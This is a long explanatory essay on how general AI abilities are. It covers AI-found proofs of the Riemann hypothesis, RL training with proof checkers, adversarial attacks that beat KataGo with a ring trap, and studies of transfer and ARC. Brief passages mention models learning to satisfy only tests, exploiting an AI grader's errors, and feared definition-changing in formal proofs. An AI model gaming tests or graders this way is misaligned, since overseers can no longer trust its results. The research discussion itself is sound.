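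This release is better evidence of generality within mathematics than Navier-Stokes was. A company that spends millions of dollars on one problem can tailor its whole effort to that problem, but it can't do so for 4,000 problems with one prompt each. The 372 successes covered most broad areas of mathematics, but a single method produced nearly all of them, so they are not 372 separate pieces of evidence about general AI.

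### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1 it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and can be drawn as points on a plane. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in this strip lie on its center line, where the real part is 1/2.

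The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most about √x. The most striking paper in OpenAI's October release proved a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that is roughly 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. This was still a huge advance, because earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI said this paper had not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more computing than the others.

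On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He also announced a proof of a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that people have already written in Lean.) They had checked four things:

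1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can never accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

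The check on the statement matters because people had worried that such proofs might change a definition or exploit a loophole in the software, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checking program went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

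### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length Alpöge's own account of the collaboration. By that account, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that he and Claude had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he found the real situation that corresponded to that setting. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

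Alpöge gave one example of Claude's contributions. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about functions relies on multiplicity, which roughly means that an expression equals zero several times over at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would replace one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should be √X lifts long. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there had been tens of such moments. He also admitted that he had little mastery of part of the theory behind the later steps, so he could not easily have supplied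 them himself.

His timeline begins with a result in OpenAI's October 6 release, so the proof also drew on the work of another company's model. The timeline ends on November 16, less than six weeks after that release.

It is hard to say how far Claude would have got alone or with someone else. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps better than any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI, and suspects that both skill and access to better models and more computing power played a part. Persiflage first compared the discovery to taking a book off a shelf in a library that contains every possible book. After a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound passive, Persiflage agreed and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

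*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. The Riemann proof is far more famous, but the model had an outstanding number theorist guiding it, so the October results are better evidence of what a model could do on its own.

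### Does AI pick off the problems that suit it?

If thousands of problems are open and AI solves a few hundred, those few hundred might share some feature that makes them easy for machines. In the summer of 2026, many people suspected that language models were mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. The unit distance result fitted that view because it was a disproof.

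Binder tested the suspicion with a list that did not depend on what AI had solved. He ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers, then counted how many had been resolved by AI or by people with heavy AI help.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Share resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
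| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 32% |

In six months, 32 of the top 100 problems had been solved, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI's success rate doesn't rise further down the list, which suggests that it isn't mostly clearing up neglected problems that mathematicians could have solved with a little effort. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both groups. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's release (78 of 372 results).

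These figures are strong evidence against the suspicion about counterexamples, but they can't rule out every kind of selection. How often papers mention a problem reflects how interesting it is more than how hard it is. AI might also favor problems that yield to a new combination of known methods. In its paper on the zeros of the zeta function, OpenAI described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. People often make progress that way too, so this would not make the achievement less real, but it would affect what to expect next. A better test would be to compare the 372 problems with the roughly 3,600 on which the model made no reported progress.

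Binder's list also contains only mathematical problems, so it can show that AI succeeds broadly within mathematics, but not whether mathematics as a whole suits machines unusually well.

### How automatic checking trains a model

There is a good reason to think that it does. In formal mathematics a computer can supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs, and the procedure goes roughly like this:

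1. The developer gives the model a statement to prove.
2. The model writes several different attempts.
3. Lean accepts or rejects each one, for a score *r* of 1 or 0.
4. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem.
5. It adjusts the model to make the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

If the model makes *k* attempts, a common way to calculate the size of the push for attempt *i* is

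Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts. The average score is 0.25, so each accepted attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each rejected one gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Nobody has to read the attempts or write out a correct solution, so the training loop can run millions of times. AlphaZero's training had the same advantage, but Lean can check proofs of almost any precisely stated theorem, which is a much wider range of problems than a board game provides.

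Most human work has no such referee.

| Task | How to tell whether an attempt succeeded | Main difficulty for training |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formal theorem | Run a proof checker | Someone must state the theorem correctly |
| Writing a program | Run tests | Tests miss faults, and a model may learn to satisfy only the tests |
| Writing a proof in prose | Ask an expert to grade it | Experts are slow and expensive |
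| Choosing a research question | See what others make of the answer | The verdict takes years, and people disagree about it |
| Planning a wedding | Ask the couple afterward | Each plan gets one trial, and tastes differ |

There is no sharp boundary between verifiable domains and the rest. Prose proofs fall in between, because no program can settle whether one is valid but mathematicians largely agree on what counts. A developer can train a second model to grade proofs by mathematicians' standards, then use those grades to train the first. The grader will sometimes be wrong, and training will then teach the first model to exploit its errors. Still, the 2025 gold medals show that models can write reliable prose proofs. It is much harder to say how well this method works where experts disagree.

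### A warning sign named in advance

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." He accepted that one could reasonably ask whether earlier successes had been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but thought the question no longer applied. He expected the methods to extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test," including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is well short of weapons grade but could be enriched further by the same process.

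Naming a result in advance prevents anyone from picking the most impressive success after the fact, but it does not show that the result was a good choice. Hofstadter named chess in advance and gave reasons, but he was wrong about what a chess champion would need.

The reasons for choosing the Riemann hypothesis are mixed. Williams traces part of its reputation to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. That story is about what an AI might do in pursuit of a goal, and gives no reason to think that only a dangerous AI could find a proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, gave a better reason in March 2026. He said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If so, a system that only recombined familiar steps would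 be unlikely to find one.

People can judge whether the proof meets Tao's description only as they come to understand it. Torres cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which might suggest a new connection. But Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's claim about testable tasks is more plausible than the idea that the Riemann proof marks a separate threshold. Language models had already made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, and the method does not depend on anything specific to prime numbers. But the proof adds only modestly to the evidence for his claim, because anyone who had followed the previous six months of progress already had good reason to believe it. The proof provides even less evidence about tasks that nobody can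 test.

A system that excels at testable tasks might help to invent better ways of training models for other tasks, because developers can test many proposed improvements to AI by measuring the results. Williams thinks that solving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization involved in improving AI models, and that faster progress might follow, but adds that nobody knows for sure. But much of AI research is deciding which experiments are worth running, and those decisions can't be checked quickly.

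Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend much beyond mathematics and code. In that case AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Proving more theorems cannot settle which of the two views is right. Researchers would need to test the same models on other kinds of tasks and study whether training in mathematics improves their performance on them.

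### Undisclosed methods

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks outsiders lack the information to take even a provisional view. The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about the model's design or training. He asked whether it had written each proof in one go and then checked it in Lean, or had gone back and forth between the two. For all anyone could tell, he wrote, the system might be a legitimate step toward AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain." (Synthetic data is training material that a computer has generated.)

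An invented example supports his main point. Suppose an OpenAI system trained mostly on formal proofs had a 50 percent chance of producing such a release, and one with broader training had a 60 percent chance. The release then favors broad training by a ratio of only 1.2. Now suppose OpenAI showed that its model had received no special training with Lean, which we would expect 5 percent of the time for the formal-proof system and 30 percent for the broader one. That would favor broad training by a ratio of 6, so this one fact about the training would be stronger evidence about generality than hundreds of theorems.

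Marcus goes too far in concluding that we can tell almost nothing. He wrote that the failure rate was unknown, but OpenAI had given the number of problems it posed, so we know that the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. More than half of the 372 problems had no complete Lean proof, which suggests that the model did not always need feedback from Lean to reach an answer, although it may have trained with Lean. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts.

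Disclosure would matter less if outsiders could use the system, because they could then test it on unrelated tasks. The October model was unreleased, and Binder reports that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models. Outsiders therefore could not test these systems or inspect their designs, whereas Deep Blue's design was published.

### A proof that nobody understands

Some objections to the Riemann proof do not concern its correctness. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, distinguish two kinds of proof. A formal proof spells out every step so that a machine can check it. An intelligible proof is an argument in ordinary language that mathematicians can follow, discuss and build on. It may contain gaps and small mistakes, but it lets readers see for themselves why a theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof should give people insight, and that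 the AI proofs have not done so.

Alpöge's proof isn't intelligible yet, but it may become so. He joked that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked OpenAI's weaker result about the zeros, which also came from a machine. Alpöge expects his own argument to become much shorter. Persiflage, who tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, welcomed the proof for that reason and wrote that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

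A machine's ability to find a proof doesn't depend on whether people understand it, though De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematicians should want from a proof. An unreadable proof is still a superhuman achievement, just as Deep Blue's moves won games whether or not Kasparov understood them.

The proof's unreadability is still a clue about how far the ability extends. The proof is correct, which a program can check, but very unclear, and no program can reliably score clarity. We would expect this if automatic checking had produced much of the skill. The evidence is weak, though, because Alpöge released the proof in a hurry and admitted that most of its length was probably unnecessary. A stronger test would be to ask a model, without expert help, to turn the 17 million lines into an explanation that number theorists could learn from.

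## Experiments that alter a task or move to another domain

Outsiders could not test the models behind the 2026 proofs, but researchers with access to a system have two ways to test how far its ability extends. They can change a detail of the task that should not matter and see whether the system still succeeds, or they can measure transfer directly by training a system in one domain and checking whether it improves in another.

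### How the two designs work

A student who gets every question on a multiplication worksheet right might be able to multiply, or might have memorized the answers. Both explanations predict a perfect score, but a new worksheet with different numbers can distinguish between them. Suppose a student who can multiply gets a new question right 95 percent of the time, and one who memorized the old answers gets it right 5 percent of the time. A single correct answer then favors the ability to multiply by 19 to 1, and a single wrong answer favors memorization by the same ratio.

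This works only if the new version is no harder than the old one. If the new worksheet has longer numbers, a student who can multiply might fail too. Careful experimenters therefore also test people on the altered task, or make it easier than the original.

In a transfer experiment, researchers test a model on many subjects, train it on one of them, such as mathematics, and then repeat the tests. They compare the model with its earlier version because models from different companies differ in many ways besides the amount of mathematics training.

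### Atari games with small changes

By 2020, reinforcement learning programs had achieved superhuman scores on all the Atari games in a standard test set. In one of these games, Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a well-known program, on ordinary Breakout and then tested it with the paddle a few pixels higher. A3C averaged 0.6 points a game, or 11.1 when the researchers gave it information about the objects on the screen. Their own system, which learned cause-and-effect rules and used them to plan, averaged 41.4.

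This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not report how well A3C played the ordinary game, so we can't tell how far its score fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames of play, when 200 million is usual for Atari programs, so it may never have played the game very well.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a much larger test with fully trained programs. They altered games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play, mostly to make the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. About 130 people each learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes, followed by an altered version for another 15. People's average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two,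 though some of the improvement may have come from practice. The programs mostly did worse on the altered versions. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the standard programs, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

Pong shows one reason for such failures. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down. Programs that trained against this opponent learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's position. If the opponent stands still after its shot, the shortcut stops working. Maps of the screen areas that influenced the programs' moves highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so researchers found the shortcut only by altering the game.

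The study's title overstates its findings. IMPALA's average score on the altered games was still above the level of expert human players, because its original score was so high that it stayed ahead even after a large drop.

### Go programs and the ring trap

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could use a copy of KataGo's network, and its training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

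The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often corrects that estimate only one move before the capture. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations before each move, more than it needs to beat the best human players, the attacker won 97 percent of games. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move.

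The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same trick against several leading programs.

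KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the usual kind was causing the weakness. The table shows how each version did against an attacker trained to beat it.

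| Version of the program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| With ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| With ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| With ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

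The repairs made attacks harder, but none stopped a new attacker. Defending against one fixed attack took little effort, but an attacker could still beat the program with a slightly different ring, in another place or with other stones inside it. People find all of these variants about equally easy to answer.

A contributor to the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had nearly the right concepts apart from one or two bugs, or whether new faults would keep turning up however many the developers fixed. Later results fall in between. Most successful attacks used a ring of stones, which suggests a single weakness that is hard to fix. But another attacker tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version running 512 simulations per move. The newest network in these tests dates from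 May 2024, so current programs may do better.

People already knew that KataGo was narrow, but the attacks showed that a program can play Go better than every human champion and still lack an idea that people can easily explain to a beginner.

### When the easy case is the rare one

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model that helps explain such gaps. The model solves the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four frame with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, in which the player slides the tiles into order. Bhatia wrote out solutions to a million random puzzles as strings of symbols and trained the model to predict the next symbol. It solved 99.9 percent of new random puzzles. It can't have done so by memorizing them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

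Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It had given its first mistakes a probability of over 97 percent.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training examples probably included none. A person finds a board one move from solved easiest because they know what the finished puzzle looks like, but the model had only needed to learn which move comes next on boards like those in its training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play left a similar gap in Go programs, since a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring unusual play.

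### Humanity's First Exam

Large language models learn from far more varied material, so fewer everyday cases should be rare for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often 18 of these models still fail at simple tasks. The exam, developed at Google, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has one question and three close variants that change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

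Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If *c* of the six answers were right, the researchers estimated the chance that four answers would all be right as

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83 percent on a single try, but its chance of getting four out of four is only 5 ÷ 15, or 33 percent. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

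On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. On the stricter measure they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would have given it 16 right answers out of 16 on only about 70 percent of the questions. It did much better because it missed about 2 percent of the questions almost every time and got nearly all the others right every time. Most other models were less consistent.

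The questions are easy for people but not trivial. Four people tried one question from each family, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them got it right. Even after this selection, people were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than 12 of the 18 models. The researchers didn't ask them to answer all four variants repeatedly, so we don't know how people would do on the stricter measure. The questions are also not a fair sample of simple tasks, because while writing the exam the researchers kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

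An AI judge attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort hardly helped on vision questions, where its strict score rose from 67 to 70 percent, but improved its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55 to 98 percent.

People did best on the pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic. Across question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. This looks like Moravec's paradox, but the questions were chosen because they had fooled a model, which is close to the kind of sampling that Narayanan criticized.

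Only about 8 percent of the wrong answers came from a model answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. For example, a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail had changed. These errors resemble the shortcut in Pong.

### What a failure shows

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People still see a difference after measuring the lines, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Kelly and colleagues found a verbal equivalent. When asked one question about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

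A single failure is weak evidence partly because people can find one by trying enough questions. Suppose a system gets 99 percent of easy questions right. A critic who tries 1,000 of them will find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. The critic would almost certainly also find an error in a system that was right only 90 percent of the time, so finding one error doesn't distinguish the two systems. Their error rates do, provided that nobody chose the questions for their results, since picking out a striking failure afterward is as misleading as picking out a striking success.

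An isolated failure can still refute a claim that a system never fails, as one defeat refutes the claim that nobody can beat KataGo. It can also reveal something about how the system works. Bhatia's model could solve scrambled boards but could not leave a solved puzzle unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it knew its goal.

Failures count against generality when they share a cause that would also affect many other tasks. The Atari programs are an example, since small changes lowered their scores in game after game. Failures also count against generality when fixing one does not fix similar ones. KataGo's developers had to retrain it to counter the ring trick, and it still lost to the next version, whereas a person who has lost to the trick can ask someone to explain it and then avoid every version.

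The exam's results are more mixed. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. When one of these models made any mistake in a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three questions. These failures look more like illusions than like a missing ability. But so many of them involve pictures that they are good evidence of a weakness in vision. They give little reason to think the models are narrow, since most of the models answered more questions correctly on one try than people did. The weakness in vision would matter a great deal in a household robot but hardly at all in a system that proves theorems.

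### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Altered tasks can show whether a system really has an ability, but not whether acquiring it made the system better at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models that did well at mathematics. Most of them had not carried their gains over to other fields. Models that had learned by reinforcement learning transferred more than models that had learned from worked solutions, which they train on by imitating every step. (Researchers call this second method supervised fine-tuning.)

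Those models also differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized open model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from solutions that a larger Qwen model wrote. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

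| Kind of test | Before training | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.)

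Both methods taught the model mathematics, but training on worked solutions cut its scores on the simplest tasks by more than half. Huan and colleagues link this damage to how much each method changed the model's writing. They asked both copies to write a resignation email. In the response from the copy trained with reinforcement learning, only 14 words or word pieces ranked differently among the original model's choices. The copy trained on worked solutions had 158 such changes, including "Wait" and "Alternatively," which belong in the solution to a hard problem.

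The transfer was also uneven, with single tests accounting for much of the average gains. Scores on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement learning. Without that test, the average gain on other reasoning falls from 20.8 points to 9.5 for reinforcement learning, and from 15.1 points to less than 1 for training on worked solutions. In the last row, much of the improvement comes from a test of answering questions in conversation, and without it reinforcement learning adds only 4 points.

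The study summarizes transfer with an index:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average proportional gain on other tests) ÷ (average proportional gain on mathematics tests)

A test with a very low starting score can dominate this index, because even a modest gain in points is a huge proportional gain. The reinforcement-learning copy has an index of 79.6 for other reasoning, but almost nine-tenths of the proportional gain behind that figure comes from ACPBench.

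A steep rise from a very low score can also mean that a model has learned the answer format a test requires. Both training methods raised ACPBench scores by about the same amount, which would fit this explanation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a clear case, in which the starting model scored 13 percent on a standard mathematics test, largely because it did not format its answers as required. Imitation training raised the score to 55 percent, partly by teaching the format, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65 percent.

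### Why the transfer results conflict

Later studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning does less damage than training on worked solutions, but they disagree about how much it helps. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that the gains from reinforcement learning outside mathematics "remain limited." In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues reported large gains. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Its score on a coding test rose from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the training contained almost no programming.

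The same study suggests that the gains owed little to mathematics in particular. The researchers trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score how much people would like each response. The chat-trained copy did almost as well on a mathematics test as the mathematics-trained one (79.2 against 79.8 percent, up from 71.6) and about as well on coding. It was far better at open-ended conversation, winning 61 percent of comparisons on one test, against 30 percent for the mathematics-trained copy. The most likely explanation is that many kinds of reinforcement learning help a model use abilities it already learned in its first stage of training on text.

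Training in other domains improves some abilities much less than others, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *When Domains Interact*, a study from February 2026, trained Qwen3-4B-Base in four domains and found that all four improved its mathematics. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. Training on mathematics raised the logic score only from about 2 to 6 percent.

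The starting model matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' study. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by the strategies that a model chooses. A model might solve a problem by checking every possibility, for example, or by reducing it to an equation. In the researchers' simplified theory, only the strategies favored in training survive, in the same proportions as before. The chance of choosing a valid strategy on a new task is then

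P(favored and valid) ÷ P(favored)

where both probabilities are those of the original model. Suppose a model originally chooses strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and training on mathematics favors A and B. On a new task where only A works, its chance of choosing correctly rises from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. On a task where only C works, the chance falls from 20 percent to zero. Identical training can therefore help with one task and ruin another, and a model that started with different habits will get different results.

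The researchers found some support for this in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or just rare.

The theory also helps explain why worked solutions had such varied effects. They reinforce only the strategies the teacher used, so the result depends on how well those strategies suit the student. The teacher here was another Qwen model, and the Qwen student improved on some knowledge and planning tests, while the Gemma student got worse on everything outside mathematics.

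The form of the training exercise may also affect how well gains carry over to other tasks. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that learning to solve mathematics problems from a fixed set of supplied text did not consistently help with broader tasks. Models that learned to look up material did better on several of these tasks, but every trained model got worse at carrying out procedures.

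The Qwen and Gemma models in these experiments are far smaller than the systems behind the 2026 proofs, and the same pattern may not hold at that scale. If it does, reinforcement learning on mathematics has probably also made those systems better at coding. It could have made them better or worse at less similar work.

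## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

Altering a task or measuring transfer requires a system that has already learned something. Researchers can also give a system tasks that are new to it and measure how efficiently it learns them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence consists of this efficiency, and that skill at a task known in advance is very poor evidence of it.

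### How developers buy skill

Chollet, then at Google, pointed out that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know about, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's makers did, or by supplying unlimited practice. He imagined a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, the program copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could do well at any given video game, but it would be no better prepared for a different game.

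OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet used the same argument to explain the AI effect. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers' ability to learn and solve problems, so he thinks people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the program with the process that produced it.

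### A formula for learning efficiency

Chollet's full definition uses the mathematics of program length. In simplified symbols, a system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of w × D / (P + E)

- w is the value we place on reaching a certain level of skill at the task. A task that the system never learns to that level adds nothing.
- D is the difficulty of generalizing, or how much a good solution differs from anything the system could get from its starting knowledge and the simplest solution to its practice examples.
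- P is prior knowledge, or how much of a good solution the system contains before it starts.
- E is experience, or how much relevant new information it receives while practicing.

Chollet measures D, P and E as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. E can exceed 1 because a slow learner has to receive the same information repeatedly. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, so the formula can guide how tests are designed but can't be used directly to score a real system.

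Suppose two systems learn a new card game until each wins 60 percent of its games against the same opponent. For both, w is 1, D is 0.6 and P is 0.2. One learns quickly, with an E of 0.8, and scores 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6. The other needs thousands more games, which raise its E to 2.8, and scores 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.2. They play equally well, but under the formula the fast learner is three times as intelligent on this task. A third system has a D of 0 because its maker wrote the whole strategy into it, leaving nothing to generalize, so it scores 0 however well it plays.

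### A puzzle in the ARC format

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, as a test to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The same unstated rule turns input into output in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. They assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that things can be counted.

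Here is a simple invented puzzle, based on a rule that Chollet uses. R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square.

```
            Input          Output

Example 1   R . . . B      . . . R B

Example 2   . B .          . B .
            . . .          . R .
            . . .          . . .
            . R .          . . .

Test        B . . R        ?
            . . . R
```

After the first example, the rule could be "move red three squares to the right." The second example rules that out, because red moves up two squares. "Move red toward blue until they touch" fits both. In the test, the two red squares touch, so a person sees them as one object and slides the whole object left:

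```
B R . .
. R . .
```

A program that moved each square separately would leave the lower one behind, because its row has no blue square. To get the answer right, a solver has to find the rule from two examples and know what counts as an object.

### Five slow years and o3

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that by early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, while the best ARC score had risen only to about 34 percent. Later that year a competition entry reached 55.5 percent. The leading entries adapted to each puzzle as they worked on it, in some cases by briefly retraining a model on that puzzle's examples.

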